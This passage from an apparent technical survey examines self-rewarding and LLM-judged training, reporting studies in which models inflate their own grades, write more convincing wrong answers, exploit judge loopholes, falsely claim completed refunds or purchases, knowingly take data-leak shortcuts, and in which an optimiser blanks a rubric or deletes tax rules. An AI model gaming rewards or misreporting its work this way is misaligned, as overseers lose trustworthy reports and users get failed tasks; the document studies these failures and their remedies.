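Africa and Ting tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. A program scored each answer, using word overlap with a reference for the summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions. *Grade inflation* is the average grade minus the average accuracy:

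| Condition | What the model writes | What sets the reward | Inflation on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | The program's score | No grade |
| Honest | An answer and a grade | The program's score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | An answer and a grade | The model's grade | About 0.92 |

When Llama's reward on the summaries was its own grade, the reward rose close to 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

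The models also overrated their summaries in the honest condition, where the reward ignored the grade, and inflation there was 0.55. Part of that inflation may come from the scoring method, since word overlap gives little credit to a good summary that uses different words. But both grading conditions used the same prompts and scoring, so the additional 0.37 comes from making the grade the reward.

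Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that on ambiguous tasks the guaranteed reward from a high grade becomes attractive earlier in training. If so, an ambiguous task such as choosing a present for a father would be among the worst for a self-graded reward.

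Mistral-7B inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and high grades as additive sources of reward. But in this condition a correct answer earned no reward by itself, so the model may have kept a skill it already had.

The experiment tested two small models and a very simple kind of manipulation. Africa and Ting point out that larger models might be less prone to grade inflation or might inflate grades more subtly.

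### From the direct route to the indirect one

In the loop that Yuan and colleagues designed, training does not directly reward the model for giving high grades. The preference pairs contain the answers but not their grades, so training on them doesn't make the model more likely to give a 5. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would produce only ties, which the loop discards.

Training the judge can partly reopen the agent's route to raising its own score without doing the task. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the meta-judge favored judgments with high scores, which pushed the judge's scores up. The judge even began to award scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points.

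Even if training doesn't change how the judge scores answers, the policy can still raise its score indirectly by learning to produce what the judge scores highly. The answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiment grew longer, which may have been a mild case of this, and later work has found a much clearer case in the same kind of loop.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers right or wrong without an answer key, and was trained with DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

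The judge might have become more lenient, or the answers more convincing. To find out which, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the judge accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the policy had learned to make more convincing mistakes. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

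The severity depends on how often the model is wrong:

acceptance rate − accuracy = share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted − share right × share of right answers rejected

The gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can reach 80 percentage points at 20% accuracy but only 10 at 90%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed reasoning. When the models could reason at length and began at 76% to 88% accuracy, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The result also varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation.

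Self-judging can also work well for a while and then fail. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, asked a model "Is the answer correct?" about its own solutions and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from roughly 30% to over 90%, almost matching a version trained on the true answers. When they continued training for far longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions repeated their final answers and used empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

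### Hacking without any training

A policy's outputs can drift towards what the judge scores highly even if the policy's weights don't change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed this with personal essays for college applications in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model scored an essay from 1 to 10 and gave feedback, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, they compared the judge's scores with those of trained human annotators who used the same rubric.

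With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy that saw each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so the inflation did not come simply from using a language model as the judge.

The problem was worse when the author and judge shared the same history. When both were given the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ones. When one was given three rounds and the other only one, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and human scores for its work were still rising at the end, which suggested that stronger models might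 be less prone to the problem.

Both models are old, but newer systems have the same problem. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser rewrote an agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly. The scores rose, but the explanations became no more informative. The developers had tuned the judge until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time on 15 software projects, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

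Picking the best of several attempts can have the same effect. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each problem and chose one that the model itself judged correct. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that passed their tests only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the share the model judged correct and the share that passed grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Which weakness training finds

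A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reinforce only those that the policy stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one with a simple product:

exposure = how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Suppose 2% of the shopping agent's reports call the present "a customer favourite", and the judge accepts 60% of those whatever the purchase. With 256 attempts per training step, the phrase produces about three undeserved rewards per step. Suppose the judge also accepts 90% of reports containing only an opening bracket, but the agent writes such a report only once in a thousand attempts. The bracket then produces about one reward every four steps. Training would probably exploit the phrase first, even though the judge accepts the bracket at a higher rate, because the agent writes the phrase much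 more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested the formula with separate judges that checked answers to mathematics problems against the correct answers. In all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited its judge, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure, but that pattern also had the highest rate of wrongful acceptance in only six of them. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, and the policy found another each time.

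Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. If only one of eight attempts earns a reward, its group-relative advantage is 2.65, compared with 0.58 for each rewarded attempt when six of eight earn one. An attempt that exploits the judge therefore has the most influence on training when genuine successes are rare, as they often are on long agent tasks.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns in the policy's earlier training data, because only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. Without planting, they saw no exploitation in 300 steps. Self-reward may carry more risk of exploitation, since a model that both writes and judges could easily produce the kind of text it scores highly.

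A more general weakness is that rubrics tend to reward an answer more for what it includes than for what it avoids. In the rubrics analysed by *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 90.2% of the weight went to things a response should contain and only 8.6% to things it should avoid. Training greatly improved scores on the inclusion criteria, but scores on the other criteria stayed flat or fell. A report on the mug could satisfy many inclusion criteria by mentioning the price, the delivery date and the father's hobbies, even if the mug suits none of them.

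### Separating, freezing and combining judges

Ignoring the grade when setting the reward removes the incentive in the dominance lemma. But in Africa and Ting's honest condition, the reward came from a program with reference answers, and anyone who has such a program has little need for self-reward. Yuan and colleagues' loop offers an easier separation, since it uses the scores but never trains the verdicts, though it gives up the improvement that judge training can bring. Africa and Ting also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it.

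Freezing the judge stops it from drifting along with the policy, but also stops its judgement from improving. The policy can still persuade a frozen judge, as happened with Zhou's. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between a frozen judge and one that changed with the policy, so changes in the judge were not the main problem in their setting.

A larger or different judge is not a complete solution either. In one of Zhou's runs, other models also accepted more of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers after training, although they had played no part in it:

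| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

When the three judges' unanimous verdict became the training reward, the share of the policy's wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Rentschler and Roberts also combined the policy's own judgements with those of three other models, but accuracy still collapsed.

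Much stronger judges may be harder to exploit, but they are expensive. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge by writing long, repetitive replies. Filters and a length rule stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers did not train with it because of its cost and usage limits. A stronger judge may also bring little benefit. *Grad2Reward* (2026) reports that, on tasks that included medical and scientific questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned nearly as much from its own judgements as from those of much larger models.

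Combining models has worked better when they contribute answers than when they judge another model's answer. In *Co-RL* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model supervised each other on mathematics. By the end of training, both were about 22 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary majority voting, which had collapsed. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), Tan, Yuan and colleagues pooled answers from several policies during training. Their method beat the best single-model self-reward by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training on true answers, but it required training several models before merging them into one.

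Tan and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones. A missed reward weakens a useful update, while an undeserved one pushes the model towards a mistake. It is therefore better for a judge to be too strict than too lenient.

### Committing to an answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge told only to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but writing its answer down first reduced this to 1.2%. Seeing the policy's answer had apparently influenced the judge's own calculation.

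Zhou then used a stricter version of the judge as the training reward. This version solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the hacking, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it judged this way, but far fewer when it acted as the policy in the format that suppressed reasoning. On programming problems, committing to a solution first helped larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can match. For the father's present, a judge that had independently chosen a day on the lake would have to reject the reel, even though both are good choices.

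### Checking against outside data

Giving the judge a small share of the correct answers can keep accuracy from collapsing during training. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on 10% of training problems, and accuracy remained stable during extended training. When the judge had correct answers on only 1%, accuracy fell slightly but did not collapse.

One possible explanation is that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. Using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward may also help. Raising the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the reward by about 0.1. If the judge has the known answer and gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001 for a wrong response, the reward is −9.2, which cancels nearly a hundred such gains. Rare checks can therefore have a large effect, provided the judge gives "Yes" a low enough probability for wrong responses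 when it has the known answer.

An outside check can also supply part of the reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict what an environment will return to an agent. The model can get a higher score from its judge by adding self-praise to its predictions. Part of the reward therefore comes from a rule-based check, which gives no credit for self-praise where the correct output is fixed. Xue and colleagues used an outcome reward from the environment and limited the agent's self-judgement to a small penalty.

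Self-reward adds ways for agents to inflate their scores, but they can also exploit measurements that people designed. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of agents that repeatedly optimised code using measured results. The measured score improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of the experiments on code for graphics processors and 46.8% of those on a set of algorithm problems.

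For presents, the outside data would have to come from the people who receive them. A 1% check would mean asking one father in a hundred, after his birthday, whether he liked his present. Nobody has tested whether so few answers, arriving weeks late and reflecting different tastes, would keep a judge's scores as accurate as known answers do in mathematics.

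## Judging a long trajectory from its record

Most agent tasks leave evidence at once, though some results, such as whether a father likes his present, may take weeks to learn. After the shopping agent tries to place an order, the store's database shows whether the order went through. A language-model judge usually can't see that database. It sees a record of the trajectory: the agent's actions, some screenshots or page text, and often the agent's own comments. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, makes the same distinction between a system's state, which includes files, databases and network connections, and an observation such as a screenshot, which shows only part of that state.

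Suppose the agent clicks "Buy", but the customer's card has expired and the last screenshot cuts off the error message. If the agent then writes "Your sneakers are on their way", everything in the record suggests that the purchase went through, even though it failed.

### When most attempts fail

Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts at difficult requests and 10 succeed. A judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures:

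| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real failures | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

The judge is right about 81 of the 100 attempts, yet 18 of the 27 it rewards are failures. If half of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have rewarded 45 successes and 10 failures, so 82% of its rewards would have gone to successes. Long tasks tend to have low success rates, so undeserved rewards are a bigger problem there.

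Accuracy is a poor guide to a judge in this situation. A better one is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of passed attempts that really succeeded) with recall (the share of successes that the judge passed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, precision is 33%, recall is 90% and F1 is 49%. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested several separate judges on trajectories from a phone-operating agent that succeeded in only 7.9% of its tasks. The most accurate judge working from the record alone was right 93.9% of the time, but its F1 score was 22.2%. A judge that rejected every attempt would have been right 92.1% of the time.

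### Correcting for known error rates

False passes don't necessarily push training in the wrong direction. With the judge in the example, a successful attempt earns 0.9 on average and a failed one 0.2, so success still pays better. The errors shrink the difference from 1 to 0.7. A developer who knows both rates can restore it:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

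The false-positive rate is the share of failures that the judge passes, here 0.2. The true-positive rate is the share of successes that it passes, here 0.9. A pass becomes 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. Successes then earn 1 on average and failures earn 0, and the 100 corrected rewards add up to 10, the true number of successes. But the formula gives every pass the same reward, so each of the 18 failures that passed still earns 1.14.

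Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, used this correction to train agents that operate desktop computers. Their judge was a separate vision-language model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. To estimate its error rates, they set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks and compared its verdicts with labels of whether the agent had succeeded. On the 840 Linux tasks in this set, their figures imply that the judge passed 48% of successes and 25% of failures. The table gives success rates on existing test tasks, with a separate agent for each operating system:

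| Training | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's verdicts as given | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The uncorrected verdicts helped even on Linux, where the judge missed more than half of the successes. Correcting them added another 5.1 percentage points on average, but only 1.6 when a single agent learned all three systems.

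It is unclear why the correction helped. Subtracting one constant and dividing by another leaves the ranking of attempts unchanged, and group-relative training would cancel both operations exactly. Sumyk and Kosovan used proximal policy optimization instead, and they acknowledge that such changes should make no difference in expectation with this kind of method, though they can affect its stability. Part of the gain may therefore come from a more suitable reward scale, or from chance, since the results have no margins of error.

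The formula also assumes that the error rates stay the same. Suppose the shopping agent learns a closing message that leads the judge to accept 60% of its failures. If the developer still uses the old rate of 20%, a failure earns (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.57 on average instead of 0. Sumyk and Kosovan note that the rates may drift as the agent improves, so a developer would need fresh labels during training. Somebody has to determine whether the agent succeeded on a large sample of tasks, though the method doesn't require a hand-written reward formula for each one.

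### Judges that accept the agent's account

A persuasive closing message could mislead a judge, because judges often accept what an agent writes about its own work. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts review 1,302 trajectories by web agents and compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the trajectories each judge passed were failures.

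The judges were separate from the agents, though GPT-4o served in both roles. Self-preference bias doesn't seem to explain its errors as a judge. On one set of web tasks, it rated the GPT-4o agent successful 50.0% of the time, compared with 42.3% according to the experts. It overrated Qwen2.5-VL, another company's model, by much more, giving it a success rate of 52.6% compared with the experts' 33.3%.

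Several of the judge's errors came from trusting the agent's comments. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had completed the purchase.

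Hand-written rules had the opposite problem of missing successes. The official scoring programs for these tasks had a precision of 83.8%, but they identified only 55.9% of the successes, while the most precise judge identified 83.1%. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. Returning to a hand-written reward would therefore produce fewer false passes but many more missed successes.

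The agents in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simulated customer-service tasks in which a program checks the final state of the database. In 36% of the 1,730 failures, the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, such as issuing a refund.

Advani then asked five separate judges to tell these false claims from real successes. The measure was how often a judge found a random false claim more suspicious than a random success, so guessing would give 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 with any prompt, even one that included the full task specification. Confident closing language raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale, whether or not the agent had succeeded. The test left out failures that the agent admitted, which are presumably easier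 to spot, so the judges' overall accuracy would be higher.

A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The classifier learned from trajectories labelled with their true outcomes, so it depends on the kind of check that self-reward is meant to replace. An agent trained against the classifier could also learn to avoid the telltale phrases.

### Hiding the agent's words and taking votes

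One remedy is to hide the agent's comments from the judge. In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) trained computer-operating agents with a separate vision-language judge that received every screenshot but none of the agent's written responses. They queried the judge several times per attempt and gave a reward only if most of the verdicts were passes, or all of them in a stricter version. Like Tan and colleagues, they had found that undeserved rewards do more harm than missed ones.

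How much a unanimous vote helps depends on whether the judge's errors are independent. In the example with 10 successes in 100 attempts, three independent verdicts would unanimously pass about 7.3 of the successes and 0.7 of the 90 failures. But suppose half of the 18 false passes come from attempts that the judge wrongly passes every time, perhaps because the error message is never in view. Then about nine failures would still pass unanimously, more than the number of successes that do.

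On OSWorld, the desktop tasks that Sumyk and Kosovan also used, the full method raised two agents' success rates by 14% and 63% relative to their starting rates. These gains also reflect practice on automatically generated tasks and further training on the test tasks without their answers, so they don't isolate the effect of the votes. The method relies on very little hand-written reward, since people supply only prompts, example tasks and a voting rule.

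Hiding the agent's words may not be enough, however. One prompt in Advani's test included only the user's requests and the tools' outputs, but the judges still scored no higher than 0.65. On a second set of tasks, where the agents wrote no closing messages, the judges tended to treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. The best judge scored 0.54, close to guessing.

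### Inspecting the environment

A judge can also look for evidence that isn't in the record. In the system that Dai and colleagues built, this takes four steps:

1. A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the task and works out what should be true if the agent succeeded.
2. It writes a probing task. If the original task was to take two photos, the probing task is to find the newest photos in the gallery.
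3. An evaluator agent carries out the probing task on the same device after the first agent has finished.
4. The evaluator summarises both trajectories as short claims, and the general model decides whether the claims are consistent.

The evaluator was usually V-Droid, which was also one of the three agents under test. It therefore sometimes gathered evidence about its own work, but a separate model gave the verdict.

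Averaged over the agents, this system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that used only the record. The difference in F1 was much larger, 83.0% against 63.6%. For the agent that succeeded in 7.9% of its tasks, F1 was 66.7%.

Probing had to be well planned to reduce both false passes and wrongful rejections. With the record alone, the judge wrongly passed 7.7% of one agent's trajectories and wrongly rejected 3.4%. Adding probes with a simple, fixed instruction cut false passes to 2.6% but raised wrongful rejections to 7.9%. With planned probes, structured comparison of the claims and repeated probing, both error rates were 2.6%.

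The approach relies on actions being easier to verify than to generate. For example, finding a file is easier than moving it to the right folder. On one set of phone tasks, V-Droid completed 66.7% of the probing tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, but only 53.6% of the original tasks, which took an average of 14.7 steps.

When Dai and colleagues used the verdicts to decide whether V-Droid should retry a task, its success rate rose from 56.5% to 67.2%, about four points more than with other judges. They left reinforcement learning for later work, so nobody knows whether an agent would learn to leave misleading evidence for the evaluator. People supplied general guidelines and examples for writing probes, but didn't write a formula or test for each task. The evaluator also needs an environment it can inspect, such as a store where it can open the order history and look for the sneakers.

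A result from Advani supports the same conclusion. Nearly half of the failures in airline and retail tasks ended in a false claim of success, compared with only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. But telecom is a single domain, and it may differ from the others in other ways.

### Robots that look successful

A robot's record is often a video, in which objects can hide one another or move out of view. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from random movements, using only a separate vision-language model's estimates of progress from video. They compared each judge's estimates with the true outcome on 40 tasks.

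When general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini estimated progress, the robots often learned behaviour that raised the estimate without completing the task. For example, a robot could earn a moderate score by holding an object near its goal. Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on only seven tasks when trained with GPT-5's estimates, and on five with Gemini's.

Schroeder and colleagues trained a specialised judge, SOLE-R1, that brought robots to the same level on 24 tasks. Training still failed on the other tasks, more often because the judge's rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from than because the robot exploited the judge's errors. The judge was again separate from the robot's policy.

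Its advantage came partly from a hand-written measure of progress. For training videos made in simulation, the researchers calculated:

remaining distance = (1 − β) × distance from gripper to object + β × distance from object to goal

The judge's developers chose β for each task and converted the remaining distance into a progress score, which the judge learned to predict. They couldn't measure these distances in real videos, so they assumed that progress rises steadily through a successful demonstration and reversed some segments to show progress being lost. Training needed to include unsuccessful movements, since a version trained almost entirely on expert demonstrations led to much more reward hacking. The developers therefore still wrote a reward for the judge's training tasks, but the judge could then score new tasks from a description in words.

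### Agents that report progress while standing still

Sometimes even a complete record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to attract more sign-ups. A simulator of visitors, which the agent couldn't reach, calculated how many would sign up after each change. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change, with three runs of six changes for each:

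| Who decides | Changes kept per run | Share of kept changes that didn't help | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 6.0 | 56% | 76.7 |
| A separate, stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% by design | 113.0 |

The site began with about 33 sign-ups, so all three methods improved it. Across all the runs, the agent described all 54 of its changes as improvements. In one run that relied on the agent's own verdicts, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer recommendations and an email form, and sign-ups fell to 91 while it logged six improvements in a row.

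The separate judge read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, and was told to reject a change unless the evidence supported it. It still rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. On a second task, with five requirements that anyone could check in the files, the same judge kept no unhelpful changes. The agent judged its own changes no better on this task than on the first, and half of the changes it kept were unhelpful. A stronger judge therefore solved the problem only when the evidence was in the record.

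The experiment was a small pilot, and its comparison favours the simulator. Park and Choi wrote the formula that determines sign-ups, so a judge could be right about real customers and still be marked wrong for disagreeing with the formula. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator showed an improvement. The judge's objection, which many website owners would share, was that the change would only add unverified sign-ups.

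On a real website, the owner could count actual sign-ups without writing a formula for how visitors behave, but would still have to choose what to count, which is an important part of specifying a reward. The agent needed very little information from the simulator. The final result was almost the same (110.0) when the agent learned only whether the simulator had accepted a change, and not the number of sign-ups.

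### Asking agents to check themselves

An agent may know that its result is invalid and submit it anyway. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data and asked them to build models that predict well on a public test set. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on hidden data. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training and test data, so the agent could look up their earlier results instead of learning a general pattern.

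Two separate judges, which could see the hidden scores, classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking on average. In a further test, the agents had to label each of their own experiments as valid or invalid and say why. The reward hacking rate was 56.3% (40 of 71 runs) with this self-assessment and 55.6% (35 of 63) without it. There is no sign that self-assessment helped, though with so few runs the test could have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points in either direction.

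For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the clear cases of reward hacking included signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut, so ignorance doesn't explain the failure. Telling agents in advance to avoid such shortcuts reduced the average rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points.

The self-assessments didn't affect any reward, so the experiment doesn't show what training on them would do. StraTA's self-judged steps differ because the environment's own program scored the outcome. In this experiment, the hidden data reliably exposed the shortcuts, but people had to prepare it for each task and keep it from the agent.

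### Programs that can overrule the judge

Another remedy is to keep the judge but not treat its verdict as final. In the case report *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with keywords, which raised their pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The judge and the agent had separate roles but used models from the same family.

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained usable scores, so the surrounding program filled in a 3 out of 5 each time. Because human scores were often close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

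The developer responded by adding fixed checks that the judge cannot override. A program limits the number of edits, rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output still has the right format. After each accepted change, it runs the test cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

Some test suites also include a case that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score signals cheating. The idea came from a faulty test case that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. In the runs that scored 100%, the agent had found and copied stored answers. It scored 68.1% without access to those files. The agent copied answers but did not alter the scoring, so this was not wireheading.

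Over roughly 50 rounds, the developer recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six followed a drop in the pass rate, including one from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 also include the empty rubric, which a human audit caught. The case report doesn't compare these results with the same system without the checks, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Of these remedies, fixed checks reintroduce the most of a hand-written reward. Limits on edits and formats can be reused across many tasks, but measuring the pass rate requires test cases with reference answers or written criteria. The checks still can't show whether an unfamiliar explanation is as good as the reference one, or whether a judge has treated a typing error as more serious than an illegal contract term. The case report lists both problems as unsolved.

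The reference answers can be wrong too. In one contract-review system, a data-import error marked some contracts as compliant even though they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the system counted this as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
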